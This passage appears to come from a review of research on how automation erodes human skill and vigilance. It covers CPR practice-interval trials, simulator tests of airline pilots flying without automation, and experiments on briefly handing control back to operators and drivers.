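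A larger study of military pilots, by Caines and Danoff in 1967, compared those with regular flying duties and those who flew only to keep up their proficiency. The proficiency-only pilots had more deficiencies, especially when they had to take in information quickly while controlling the aircraft. Those who had flown on this reduced basis for two years or more did worse than the rest. The researchers did not assign pilots to these roles, so other differences between them may have contributed. Still, the result suggests that a small, regular amount of flying may not maintain every part of an expert's skill.

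### Trials of how often to practise

A retention experiment shows when people have lost too much skill, but not which practice schedule would have prevented the loss. To learn that, researchers have to assign people to different schedules and compare the results. The best examples concern cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the chest compressions and breaths given to someone whose heart has stopped. CPR resembles taking over from automation in that many health workers need it rarely and have no time to rehearse when they do.

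In *Optimal training frequency for acquisition and retention of high-quality CPR skills*, Anderson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned participants to train every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months for a year. The participants were nurses from the wards, operating rooms, intensive care unit and emergency department of a hospital in Sudbury, Ontario, according to NOSM (2019), a medical school affiliated with one of the researchers. In each session, a nurse performed two-minute rounds of CPR on a manikin, with a visual display and spoken coaching, until she or he achieved an excellent performance or had made three attempts. A performance was excellent if at least 90 per cent of compressions had the right depth and rate and let the chest rise fully in between.

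At the end of the year, the researchers tested 167 people. Excellent performance was far more common among those who had trained monthly:

| Training interval | Share performing excellent CPR at 12 months |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 58% |
| 3 months | 26% |
| 6 months | 21% |
| 12 months | 15% |

Monthly training beat each of the other schedules by more than chance would readily explain. It also took little time, with no more than six minutes of compressions a session. However, 42 per cent of the monthly group did not meet the standard.

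The trial does not show whether the nurses forgot less or learned more. Only 5 per cent had performed excellent CPR at the start, so most had no mastery to lose. The monthly group also had many more sessions than the others and shorter gaps between them. This hardly matters to a hospital choosing a schedule, because monthly sessions bring both. It does matter when working out how often already competent operators need a refresher, because they might manage with fewer sessions.

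In *Training interval in cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, Oermann, Krusmark and colleagues (2020) kept the number of sessions the same for everyone. They gave each of 475 nursing students four sessions and randomly assigned the students to have them a day, a week, a month or three months apart. Silva, Couto and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of acquisition and retention of cardiopulmonary resuscitation skills*, summarize this work as suggesting that training start with sessions up to a week apart, then lengthen the gap to one to three months.

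Silva and colleagues ran a newer trial with medical students in São Paulo, who practised CPR every three or every six months. At six months, both groups had a median score of 98 per cent. The researchers suggested that a six-month interval may be enough, but the trial is too weak to establish that. The planned sample of 56 students was chosen to detect only a large difference, and only 43 were tested. The students had also performed real CPR a median of two and a half times in the previous six months, so most had not gone without practice between sessions.

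The final test was also lenient, because it took each student's best score from up to three attempts on a manikin that gave feedback. Earlier in the same trial, the median score was 60 per cent without feedback and 95 per cent with it, although the researchers acknowledge that repetition may explain some of the rise. The final test did not measure how well students in either interval group would perform on a first attempt without feedback.

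Other results are mixed. Silva and colleagues cite a trial in which 87 children's health workers received either monthly feedback or the usual annual training. Monthly feedback improved the depth of their chest compressions but not their overall performance. *What can be learned from the literature about intervals and strategies*, a review of CPR retraining for staff who treat children, found no agreed interval. Sessions held monthly or more often generally improved performance, while less frequent ones gave inconsistent results. Even two minutes a month showed promise. The reviewers noted that frequent sessions can lead many people to drop out, and that nobody could link the benefit directly to patients' survival. European guidelines recommend repeating resuscitation training every two years, according to *Emergency training in medical practices and resuscitation quality*, a German study.

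The CPR trials favour short, frequent practice over a long annual course, but they do not establish how often people in other jobs should practise. They also test only part of the ability to take over from automation, because a nurse practising on a manikin already knows that it needs CPR.

### Practice frequency for pilots

There appears to be no comparable trial for airline pilots, so the evidence the FAA wants before an airline sets a quota is still missing. Tests of serving pilots have compared people whose recent practice already differed, which is a weaker design.

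An experiment at Delft University of Technology comes closer, though with novices. Wijlens, Zaal and Pool (2020), in *Retention of Manual Control Skills in Multi-Axis Tracking Tasks*, taught 38 people, nearly all students, to correct the pitch and roll of a simulated airliner with a sidestick. The aircraft was hard to control because it was flying close to a stall at 41,000 feet. Everyone completed 100 runs of 90 seconds over four days. The researchers then divided them into three groups with similar performance. One group had no practice for six months, another had a refresher session after three months, and the third had sessions after two and four months. Each session consisted of five runs, or seven and a half minutes of flying.

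When they first came back, all three groups made larger errors than at the end of training, on average by about 15 per cent in pitch and a third in roll. The group that returned after six months had not lost significantly more than those that returned after two or three, so most of the loss seems to have come early. This fits the suspicion that a straight line misses a steep initial drop. Participants relearned quickly, and most were back to their old level after 25 more runs.

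At six months, the group with one practice session had the largest errors, although the researchers had expected the group with none to do worst and the group with two to do best. The differences between the three groups were not statistically significant. Only the group with two sessions had errors that were not significantly larger than at the end of training, which hints at a benefit. But with 12 or 13 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a useful effect. It also tested only control skills, the part of flying that Mengelkoch and colleagues had found to last best.

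Wijlens and colleagues used novices because pilots cannot reasonably stop flying for six months for an experiment. An airline could still test practice frequency by keeping every pilot on the normal schedule and randomly assigning extra simulator sessions every month, every three months or every six. After a year, each pilot would face an unannounced failure that the sessions had not covered, and examiners who did not know how often the pilot had practised would score the first attempt.

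## Simulator tests of working airline pilots

Researchers usually test how automation has affected working pilots by putting them in a flight simulator, switching off the automation and counting their mistakes. Most of the pilots could still control the aeroplane by hand, although those with little recent practice tended to fly less accurately. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight and dealing with instruments that gave false readings than they had with flying by hand. Pilots who had rehearsed such failures in training did no better, perhaps because the training was too predictable.

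### Sixteen pilots without their automation

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines. The seven captains and nine first officers averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, including 623 in the past year. In a session of about five hours, they flew arrivals, approaches and missed approaches (the climb away when a pilot cannot land) at Memphis, an airport that was new to most of them. A copilot working for the researchers did routine jobs when asked but did not point out problems or suggest solutions.

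To test control skills, the researchers varied how much of the flying the automation did. Sometimes the autopilot followed a programmed route. At other times the pilots flew it by hand, either with the flight director and automatic throttle or on raw data, setting the thrust themselves. The researchers counted an error when the aeroplane was more than 10 knots from its assigned speed or 300 feet from its assigned altitude, or far enough off course to push the indicator to the end of its scale.

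By this standard, the pilots flew well on raw data. During the arrival, they missed only one of 48 course assignments. On the approach, one of the 16 strayed too far sideways and two too far vertically, but they quickly noticed and broke off the approach.

The missed approach, when a lot happens quickly, was harder. On raw data the pilots missed 12 of 32 speed assignments (38 per cent), compared with 2 of 32 (6 per cent) with the flight director and automatic throttle. The paper's text reverses this comparison, but its results table is clear. Because the pilots lost both aids at once, the extra errors might come from setting thrust by hand as much as from flying without steering commands.

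Casner and colleagues then tested navigation, a cognitive skill, by taking away the flight management computer, which stores the route, tracks the aeroplane's position and moves on to each new leg automatically. Without it, the pilots had to use radio beacons and a paper chart. All had learned to do this early in their training, but none had kept it up.

Fifteen of the 16 pilots tuned the beacon correctly, and 15 flew to it without difficulty. But seven (44 per cent) misplaced the missed approach point, where a pilot who still cannot see the runway has to climb away. Six then flew the wrong heading, and three had descended below the minimum altitude for the approach. Only one pilot made no errors. The pilots evidently remembered how to work the equipment, but they made mistakes in checking the chart, judging where they were and deciding what to do next, tasks that Casner described to Inside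 Science as "flat-out intellectual work".

The researchers also made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that normally alerts the crew to such faults:

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Consequence | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 100% | 69% | 75% strayed more than 300 feet from their altitude | 81% |
| Pilot's heading indicator was skewed | 94% | 63% | 38% strayed from their heading | 56% |
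| All airspeed readings were false | 100% | 94% | 94% triggered the stall warning | 94% |

Almost all the pilots noticed each fault, which is the first step in taking over, but many did not take the next step in time. When the altimeter lagged, all five pilots who failed to check the other altimeters left their assigned altitude.

The airspeed failure resembled the one on flight 447. Fifteen of the 16 pilots followed the false readings until the control column shook to warn of a stall. Fourteen responded to the first warning by lowering the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots solved the problem after no more than two warnings, and the other half had between four and 13. All but one eventually diagnosed the fault, which the crew of flight 447 never did. In a real cockpit a second pilot might have spoken up sooner, so a full crew would probably get into the same trouble less often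 than these figures suggest.

### What the 747 pilots had practised

Eleven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but left the flight director on. Only two ever practised without it. Casner and colleagues found no significant link between recent practice and accuracy in the hand-flown tests. This is only weak evidence that practice without the flight director is unnecessary, because so few pilots did it that they could hardly have found a link.

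Seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline's recurrent training at least sometimes covered puzzling instrument readings. They did no better than the other nine on any of the three failures, though a comparison this small could miss a useful benefit. Still, the result counts against assuming that pilots can handle false readings just because the subject appears in their training records. The researchers suggested that airlines may rehearse a few familiar failures and leave out the general skill of working out what is wrong.

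About every two minutes, an experimenter also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the immediate task, the flight more generally, or something unrelated. They were thinking about something unrelated 20 per cent of the time when the autopilot was flying, and 7 per cent of the time when they flew on raw data themselves. This supports the idea that manual control holds a person's attention, at least while it lasts.

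Pilots whose minds wandered more made more errors when navigating without the computer. The correlation was 0.56, so mind-wandering accounted for roughly 30 per cent of the variation in errors. Mind-wandering correlated more strongly (0.76) with the number of stall warnings a pilot set off during the airspeed failure. It did not correlate significantly with hand-flying errors.

Casner and colleagues took this as a sign that pilots keep their cognitive skills by following what the automation does, and lose them by habitually thinking about other things. If so, better monitoring might preserve some skills without extra manual flying. But a pilot who was tired or bored that day might have daydreamed more and navigated worse without having lost any skill over the years. With only 16 pilots, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the navigation correlation runs from about 0.09 to 0.83. The researchers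 doubted whether people can be trained to keep their minds on a system that seldom fails.

### Recent flying and accuracy

Other researchers have found that recent practice does matter for control skills. Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, tested 66 volunteer Boeing 737 pilots from a British low-fare airline. They flew an approach on raw data, in cloud and a crosswind, with one engine shut down. The runway was still hidden at the minimum height, so they had to climb away on the remaining engine. An examiner rated the manual skills of 78 per cent as desirable and those of the other 22 per cent as tolerable, which meant the pilots were not necessarily endangering the aeroplane but should not serve as an example to others.

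Ebbatson also asked how many manual approaches each pilot had flown in the past month, counting those on which the pilot disconnected the autopilot by about the start of the final approach. The answers ranged from none to ten. Pilots who had flown more of them kept a steadier speed in the test, which matters because a pilot who lets the speed fall too far on an approach may stall or land hard. Among the 46 pilots in this analysis, the correlation between recent manual approaches and speed variation was −0.44 after allowing for total flying hours, so recent manual approaches accounted for about a fifth of the remaining differences in speed control between pilots. Total flying hours did not predict performance.

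Ebbatson concluded that recent manual flying matters more than long-term manual experience, but the evidence for that comparison is weaker than it appears. The significance levels in the thesis fit one-tailed tests for recent flying, which make it easier to find an effect in the expected direction, but two-tailed tests for long-term experience. With two-tailed tests for both, only five of the 12 reported correlations with recent flying would remain significant, against six for long-term experience. Ebbatson also had 74 performance measures to choose from, so a few correlations should look significant by chance. Of the 11 correlations that would remain significant, ten involve how the pilots moved the controls and only one, steadiness of speed, involves what the aeroplane did.

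In *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested a larger sample of 126 pilots, chosen at random from one European airline. Of these, 69 flew the Airbus A320 on short routes and 57 flew the A340 on long ones, and both groups included captains and first officers. In the simulator, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before touchdown. The pilots then had to follow the radio beams that mark the path to the runway, through low cloud and gusty wind. The type of route predicted their accuracy better than total experience, experience on the aircraft type or years since flight school.

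Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar (2018) measured the difference in *Stirring the Pot*, a further analysis of the same flights. The short-haul pilots had each made about 16 landings in the past month, and the long-haul pilots about three. The cockpit display shows distance from the beams in dots, and a pilot in a licence test must stay within one dot. Between 1,000 and 270 feet, the short-haul pilots were typically about 0.15 dots from the beams and the long-haul pilots about 0.29, which is about twice as far but still well within the limit.

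They also moved the sidestick more, and more often in roll and pitch at the same time, like the novice operators Bainbridge described. By contrast, Ebbatson's pilots with more recent practice made gentler control inputs. Constant correction takes attention that a pilot may need to deal with the failure.

Individual pilots can exceed the limit even when the average is within it. In *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues counted the pilots who exceeded one dot at any point, probably using part of the same data. Seven of 27 long-haul captains did (26 per cent), compared with two of 30 short-haul first officers (7 per cent). With so few failures, a gap this large could arise by chance about 7 per cent of the time. The typical deviations give clearer evidence of a difference between the groups, with very large effect sizes,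 expressed as correlations, of 0.73 sideways and 0.74 vertically.

However, these captains were on average 20 years older than the first officers. The first officers had also practised manual flying in their last two simulator sessions, while the captains had worked more on decisions. The 126-pilot comparison accounts better for age and rank, but not for the difference in aircraft. An A340 weighs more than four times as much as an A320 and approaches faster. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, and the researchers argued that pilots should be able to fly them with similar precision, but acknowledged that the difference in type might explain some of the results, particularly the stick movements.

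Gillen (2010), in *Diminishing Skills?*, found no such gap between pilots of large and small airliners. An examiner graded 30 US airline pilots on five raw-data manoeuvres, flown without a briefing. In 20 hours of flying, the 12 wide-body pilots typically made two take-offs and landings, and the 18 narrow-body pilots as many as 12 to 15. The two groups' grades did not differ significantly. Gillen suggested that the wide-body pilots' longer experience on older aeroplanes made up for their fewer landings. The small sample is a simpler explanation, because a comparison of 12 people with 18 can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. A five-point grade is also less precise than a recording of the flight path.

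Both of Gillen's groups averaged below 4, the grade that met the standard for an airline pilot's licence. The averages ranged from less than 2.4 for flying a holding pattern to 3.2 for the take-off. Yet all 30 pilots had agreed, at least somewhat, that they could use raw data alone to fly an approach, a missed approach and a take-off with an engine failure. Their opinions of their own skill did not match their grades, so an airline cannot rely on pilots to judge for themselves when they need more practice.

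### How the same skill can look both intact and eroded

Some of the disagreement with Casner and colleagues comes from the scoring. They counted a course error only if it pushed the indicator to the end of its scale. A typical long-haul pilot in the German tests, who was 0.29 dots from the beams, would have made no error by that standard. Many pilots who got a 3 from Gillen's examiner, the grade for small deviations that the pilot promptly corrected, would also have made no error. Casner and colleagues also tested only pilots of 747s, so they could not see whether pilots who land more often would have been more accurate.

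| Test | Pilots | How the researchers judged hand flying | Link with recent practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casner and colleagues | 16 volunteers, long-haul 747 | Large errors in course, speed and altitude | None found, but only two practised on raw data |
| Ebbatson | 66 volunteers, short-haul 737 | Examiner's rating, flight path and control movements | Steadier speed after more manual approaches |
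| Haslbeck and Hoermann | 126 chosen at random, A320 and A340 | Distance from the approach path | Short-haul pilots about twice as accurate |
| Gillen | 30, various airliners | Examiner's grades from 1 to 5 | No difference between wide-body and narrow-body pilots |

The results are consistent if disuse makes hand flying less precise long before it makes most pilots lose control. Casner and colleagues called this rustiness. An extra seventh of a dot of deviation is harmless on a calm approach with plenty of fuel, but small errors leave less room for recovery close to a stall at high altitude or just after an engine failure.

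The low grades in Gillen's study are harder to explain by scoring alone. Pilots did worst on the holding pattern, which tests cognitive skills as well as control skills because they must work out how to enter it, time each leg and correct for wind. Gillen noted that pilots rarely if ever fly one on raw data. They did best on take-off, which they fly regularly. These results are consistent with the navigation errors that Casner and colleagues saw, and suggest that an approach along a radio beam is too narrow a test of whether pilots can take over from automation.

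### Rehearsed failures and surprises

Pilots in scheduled training usually know roughly what is about to go wrong. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013), Casner, Geven and Williams tested how much this knowledge helps. They gave 18 airline pilots three events that airlines must cover in regular training: a stall, wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each pilot faced the events both in the form familiar from training and less predictably, as they might occur on a real flight.

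In the familiar form, the pilots responded appropriately and much alike. When the same events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. The same pilots took both versions, so differences in ability or experience cannot explain the result. The researchers concluded that pilots get plenty of practice at carrying out a response, but little at recognising the event and choosing the right response. This would also explain why the 747 pilots who had rehearsed puzzling instruments gained no visible advantage.

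Landman and colleagues tested a remedy in *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018). Twenty pilots practised handling control problems in a simulated aeroplane that was largely unfamiliar to them. Ten practised in a predictable, unvarying way, while the other ten practised the same problems in a varied, hard-to-predict order and setting. All 20 then had to apply what they had learned in a surprise scenario.

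The pilots with unpredictable training took longer to identify the failures during practice, but understood and handled the surprise failure better. An instructor who judged the two methods by how smoothly the practice sessions went would therefore have chosen the less effective method. The groups did not differ significantly on two control tests, which is one reason to attribute the result to the training rather than to a difference in general flying ability.

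This is some of the best evidence on how to design recurrent practice, because the researchers varied the training instead of asking pilots what they had done. But the experiment was small, and it tested transfer to a new situation rather than retention, since the pilots did not spend months flying with automation between the practice and the surprise test. An airline could reasonably adopt unpredictable training on this evidence, because varying the failures need not add simulator time, but it would still have to find out how often to repeat the training.

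An airline may have thousands of proficiency check results, most of them passes. If the pilots knew what was coming, those results measure only how well they respond once they have recognised the failure. Pilots do worse when a failure is unexpected, so a safety claim that multiplies a hazard rate by the rate at which pilots failed these checks would make takeovers look safer than they are.

### Pilots who practise and pilots who don't

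Haslbeck and colleagues argued that skilled pilots are more willing to take part in a test of manual flying, so the airline rostered nearly all of their participants as part of normal duty. The volunteers in the other tests may therefore be better than the average pilot. Ebbatson's volunteers also had three advantages that pilots lack in a real takeover. They had just completed a four-hour session for their licence check, they knew in advance that the autopilot would not be available, and they could get the feel of the aeroplane before the exercise began.

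None of the researchers had tested their pilots before the pilots began to use automation. A pilot who cannot navigate without the flight computer may have lost the skill, or may never have been good at it. The 747 pilots said they had once been well trained, but this is only their recollection. A 1995 experiment by Veillette comes closer to isolating the effect of automation, though it too compared different people. According to Haslbeck and colleagues, pilots accustomed to automated flight decks strayed further from the ideal path than pilots accustomed to conventional ones.

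Skill can also affect how much pilots practise. Some pilots told Ebbatson that hand flying was a "catch 22". If they switched off the automation they risked straying outside the permitted limits, and if they left it on their skills would fade. A confident pilot is likely to worry less about the limits and so fly by hand more often. Such a pilot would have many recent manual approaches and a good test result even if the practice had added nothing. This objection applies less to the comparison between short-haul and long-haul pilots, because their routes largely determine how often they land, but the two groups also flew different aircraft, which could have affected their results.

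Nor can these tests show how fast pilots lose a skill, because each pilot was tested on only one occasion. This has not stopped a figure from entering newer work. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, proposes regular manual exercises in the simulator and in service, and uses a mathematical model to decide how often pilots need them. The model assumes that skill falls exponentially without practice:

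R(*t*) = R(0)e^(−λ*t*),

where R(0) is the pilot's skill at the last practice, R(*t*) is the skill remaining after time *t*, and λ sets the speed of the loss. Leonidov wants pilots to practise before their skill falls below 80 per cent of its starting level.

For cognitive skills, Leonidov assumes a loss of about 30 per cent in four months and attributes it to the 2014 experiment by Casner and colleagues, who reported no such loss. The four months come from an older experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, which Casner and colleagues describe in their introduction. At that rate of loss, λ is about 0.09 a month, and a pilot would reach the 80 per cent threshold after two and a half months. That interval may be sensible, but the 747 tests provide no evidence for it.

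## Experiments on handing control back for a short time

Casner and colleagues found that the 747 pilots they tested had less mind-wandering when flying by hand than when the autopilot was on. A hand-back period is meant to preserve some of that attention after the automation is back on. In the best-known experiment, people who watched engine gauges themselves for ten minutes later noticed about twice as many automation failures as people who had no such break. But five-minute hand-backs had no carry-over effect in a later experiment. Drivers were also not measurably more alert, and took over no faster, ten minutes after a period of manual driving.

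### A simulated cockpit with imperfect automation

Most of these experiments use the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a NASA computer program that puts three simplified cockpit tasks on one screen. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes one setup. In the tracking task, the participant uses a joystick to keep a moving circle in the centre of a window. In the fuel task, the participant keeps two main tanks at a set level by switching pumps on and off, while individual pumps occasionally stop for a minute. In the monitoring task, the participant watches four gauges showing engine temperatures and pressures, and presses a key when a pointer begins to hover around the wrong part of its scale.

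Participants do a tracking task and a fuel-management task by hand throughout, while a computer monitors the gauges. When the computer detects a fault, a red light comes on and the computer corrects the fault within four seconds. When it misses one, a green "OK" light stays on, and the participant has ten seconds to notice the pointer and press the right key. In the 1992 version, 16 faults occurred every ten minutes, and the computer missed either two or seven of them. The main measure of vigilance is the share of the computer's missed faults that the participant detects.

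People catch a much smaller share of faults when they are only backing up the computer. *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a US Navy report, collects seven conference papers on the subject. According to two of them, non-pilots caught over 75 per cent of faults when they monitored the gauges alone, but only about 32 per cent of the faults that the computer missed. The decline appeared after about 20 minutes. Eight experienced pilots did better than 12 non-pilots but showed the same pattern, falling from about 70 to 55 per cent.

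Participants learn the three jobs in a short practice session, responding to a fault takes one key press, and each experiment lasts about two hours at most. The results therefore apply to vigilance over minutes. They cannot show whether handing back control every week would preserve a pilot's ability to fly on raw data over months, or whether someone who noticed a fault would know what to do about it.

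### Ten minutes of manual monitoring

Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, tested a hand-back over three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, everyone in one group took over the gauges from the computer for ten minutes. In another group, only people whose detection of failures had so far fallen below a set standard did so. Other participants had the automation on throughout. Every group was poor at noticing failures during the first 40 minutes. After the hand-back, both hand-back groups caught significantly more failures than the participants who had the automation on throughout.

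More of the data appear in an earlier paper, the last in Morrison's collection, which has Hilburn as a fourth author and seems to describe the same experiment. The participants were 18 non-pilots, or six to a group if the groups were equal. Before the hand-back, they caught about 35 per cent of the failures. The researchers put the average benefit at "about 62%". O'Hara and Higgins later put it at about 66 per cent in their review for the US nuclear regulator.

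Both figures must be relative increases, because adding 66 percentage points to 35 per cent would give a detection rate above 100 per cent, and adding 62 would give one close to it. A two-thirds increase on 35 per cent gives about 58 per cent, which is close to a result in another paper in the Navy report, by Hilburn and colleagues. In the first ten minutes after the hand-back, the two groups caught an average of 60 per cent of the failures, against roughly 30 per cent for the comparison group. The hand-back therefore cut the share of failures that people missed from about 70 to 40 per cent. The two papers disagree on whether there were three or four sessions, so these figures are best treated as approximate.

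Handing control back only to poor monitors worked about as well as handing it back to everyone, but the experiment was a weak test of whether good monitors need hand-backs. Hilburn and colleagues give the standard as 57 per cent detection, and the average was about 35 per cent. Most people in the selective group had therefore probably fallen below the standard and received the same ten-minute hand-back as the group in which everyone got one. A better test would need a group with more good monitors.

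Experienced pilots started from a higher level, but those who had a hand-back also detected more failures afterwards than those who did not. This suggests that experience does not remove the problem or stop hand-backs from helping, at least on a simple monitoring task.

The benefit faded over about the next half-hour. In a further experiment, non-pilots took over the gauges twice, during the fifth and eighth of twelve ten-minute blocks. They caught significantly more failures after the hand-backs began than before. The researchers thought that repeated hand-backs might prevent the decline "for an indefinite period of time", but two hand-backs in two hours are not enough to establish that. People may become as used to regular hand-backs as they do to the automation, and the second or third might help less than the first.

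O'Hara and Higgins found no other study that directly tested whether adaptive automation helps people manage its failures, and called the support "quite limited". They also misreported the rule for the selective group by reversing it, saying that people gave the gauges back only if they had performed badly. Their assessment of the support is still fair, and a less favourable experiment was already 13 years old when they wrote.

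### Shorter hand-backs and different failure rates

That experiment was a doctoral dissertation by Jones (2007), *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*. It tested whether a hand-back of only five minutes would work if it came often enough. Fifty-four undergraduates used the same task battery in four 25-minute sessions. Half of them took over the gauges for five minutes at a time, with about 20 minutes of automation in between, and the other half never took over. Jones also split the students equally between automation that caught 30, 60 or 90 per cent of faults.

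While they had control, the students in the hand-back group detected more malfunctions and responded faster. The improvement did not carry over once the automation came back on.

Jones's result deserves at least as much weight as the earlier one. The hand-back and comparison groups had 27 students each, enough for a good chance of detecting a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation. A doubling of the detection rate would probably have shown up. The 1993 experiment, with about six people in each group, could reliably detect only a very large effect, and significant results from experiments that small tend to exaggerate the size of the effect. Mouloua, who co-wrote the earlier studies, supervised Jones's dissertation, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the different outcome.

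Still, Jones did not repeat the original experiment exactly. Five minutes may be too short to change how people watch the gauges, even if ten is enough. When the automation was only 30 per cent reliable, students in both groups had to catch most of the faults themselves, so it made less difference whether the automation was on or off. Each group had only nine students at each level of reliability, too few to show whether the hand-back worked at one level and not at another. Nobody appears to have compared five-minute and ten-minute hand-backs while keeping everything else the same.

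Avril, Cegarra and colleagues (2021) studied where people look. Their participants used an open-source version of the battery for 90 minutes, with automation at four levels of reliability from 0 to 100 per cent. Some had static automation, and others took over the automated task in planned sessions. Under static automation, participants spent less and less time looking at the automated task if the automation never failed, and more and more if it never worked.

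Planned takeovers made both of these trends much weaker. The result for perfectly reliable automation is more useful because it is closer to the situation of an airline crew whose autopilot has worked on every flight for months. When automation never fails, researchers cannot score how well people detect failures, so eye movements are one of the few ways to study the people monitoring it. However, people can look at a gauge without noticing that it is wrong, which was also Bainbridge's objection to log-keeping.

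Planned takeovers also weakened the trend at the other extreme, which is less welcome because people whose automation never works should look at the task more and more. Perhaps they learned what they needed to know about the task while they were in charge of it. Or regular hand-backs may make people's monitoring less responsive to what the automation is doing. Only a measure of missed faults could settle which explanation is right.

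### Scheduled manual driving

Wu, Kihara and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of scheduled manual driving on drowsiness*, tested how people respond to a signal to take over, whereas the battery tests whether they notice failures. They put 115 people, spread evenly in age from 20 to 70, in a driving simulator for 31 minutes. The simulated car drove itself, then signalled the driver to take over just before a collision would occur. One group had also driven by hand for ten minutes, finishing ten minutes before the signal.

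The researchers asked drivers how sleepy they felt and measured the length of their blinks with electrodes near the eyes, because blinks get longer as people become drowsy. Manual driving reduced drowsiness, but after ten more minutes of automated driving the difference was no longer statistically significant. Younger drivers who had driven by hand did not take over significantly better or worse than those who had not. Older drivers who had driven by hand were significantly slower to steer and to brake.

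Wu and colleagues concluded that scheduled manual driving cannot keep drivers alert for ten minutes afterwards. This is slightly too strong, since a non-significant result does not rule out a small benefit. But a benefit too small to detect among more than a hundred drivers is not enough for a safeguard against collisions. Wu and colleagues also advised against unnecessary switching between manual and automated driving for older drivers. The experiment does not show why switching slowed these drivers. The extra changes of role may have tired or confused them, or made them less sure whether they or the car was in charge.

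An earlier study cited by Wu and colleagues found that a scheduled period of manual driving helped drivers stay alert during an automated journey. *Exploring the effect of driver drowsiness on takeover performance during automated driving*, a review of the literature, also lists scheduled manual driving as a helpful measure. These findings need not conflict with the 2019 result, because a driver may be more alert over the whole journey, or for the first few minutes after handing back control, and still be drowsy again ten minutes later.

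Drivers who are less drowsy may not take over any better. The same review reports that other activities, such as using a phone, made drivers less drowsy but slower to brake when they had to take over. In *Age related differences in takeover performance*, older drivers were less likely to become drowsy than younger ones but took over less well. A test of hand-backs in cars therefore has to measure the takeover itself, as Wu and colleagues did. Their design came closest to a real demand to take over, but each driver faced only one, and steering round an obstacle is already familiar to drivers.

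| Experiment | Hand-back | What the automation did | Result once the automation was back on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues | 10 minutes, once | Missed some engine faults | About 60% of failures detected at first, against 30% without a hand-back, then fading |
| Jones | 5 minutes, repeated | Missed 10%, 40% or 70% of engine faults | No improvement in detection |
| Avril and colleagues | Planned sessions within 90 minutes | Failed always, never or sometimes | Smaller changes in how long people looked at the automated task |
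| Wu and colleagues | 10 minutes, once | Asked for a takeover after about half an hour | No significant benefit after 10 minutes, and slower reactions in older drivers |

The results differ most on how long the benefit lasts, which a designer would need to know. Parasuraman and colleagues found a large effect during the ten minutes after the hand-back, while Wu and colleagues found none at the end of ten minutes. The difference may be due to the tasks, because people using the task battery were busy with tracking and fuel, while the drivers had little to do once the car was driving. The benefit may fade faster during monotony than during other work.

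### Why a hand-back might improve monitoring

A hand-back could work by renewing people's attention to the task, teaching them more about it, or reducing their trust in the automation. The reason matters because other remedies might have the same effect with less effort. If people trust the automation too much, for example, accurate information about its failures might help as much as ten minutes of manual work.

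Better knowledge of the task is the least convincing explanation for the 1993 results. Non-pilots had already practised on the gauges and could catch more than 75 per cent of faults when in sole charge, so they knew what a fault looked like. They also lost much of the benefit within half an hour, and people do not usually forget how to read a gauge that quickly. The task battery has almost nothing new to learn during a hand-back, but a hand-back might teach far more in a real plant, where the operator has to learn how the process has changed since the start of the shift.

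Renewed attention fits the timing better. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, found that people monitor automation poorly when manual tasks compete for their attention. Tracking and fuel management both require constant action, so participants neglect the gauges the computer is monitoring. Taking charge of the gauges for ten minutes may make checking them a habit again, until the other tasks gradually draw their attention away. The eye movements that Avril and colleagues recorded are consistent with this.

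The best evidence on trust comes from an experiment by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, which had no hand-back. They gave 24 adults automation of either constant or variable reliability for two hours. In the constant condition, the computer caught 87.5 per cent of faults throughout for half the people and 56.25 per cent for the other half. In the variable condition, it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. The computer therefore missed the same average number of faults in both conditions, four and a half every ten minutes.

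People with variable automation soon caught more than 80 per cent of the faults that the computer missed, while people with constant automation continued to miss most of them. The two groups had been equally good when they did the job by hand. The variable-automation group might have caught more faults by shifting attention to the gauges from tracking and fuel management, but they did not do significantly worse at those tasks. With 12 people in each condition, though, a modest decline could have gone undetected.

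The researchers explained the difference with the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", in which people form a fixed view of a device and stop questioning that view because the device keeps behaving the same way. On this account, people using variable automation never settle on a fixed view. Among people with constant automation, those whose computer caught 56 per cent of faults monitored it no better than those whose computer caught 87.5 per cent. This supports Langer's idea over the simpler explanation that people estimate how reliable the computer is and watch it accordingly, because in that case the first group should have watched much more closely.

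For the last 20 minutes, the researchers switched the automatic monitoring off completely. People who had been using constant automation improved but did not catch up with the others, even though they had the same gauges and keys and no computer to rely on. Their two hours with constant automation still affected their performance. Of the experiments with the battery, this one comes closest to a full takeover, and it suggests that the effects of poor monitoring can outlast the automation.

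A hand-back might work by disturbing a fixed view in the same way, but the computer does not monitor the gauges during a hand-back, so the person learns nothing new about how often it fails. Avril and colleagues found that people who trusted static automation more looked at it less, but this correlation does not show that a hand-back works by lowering trust.

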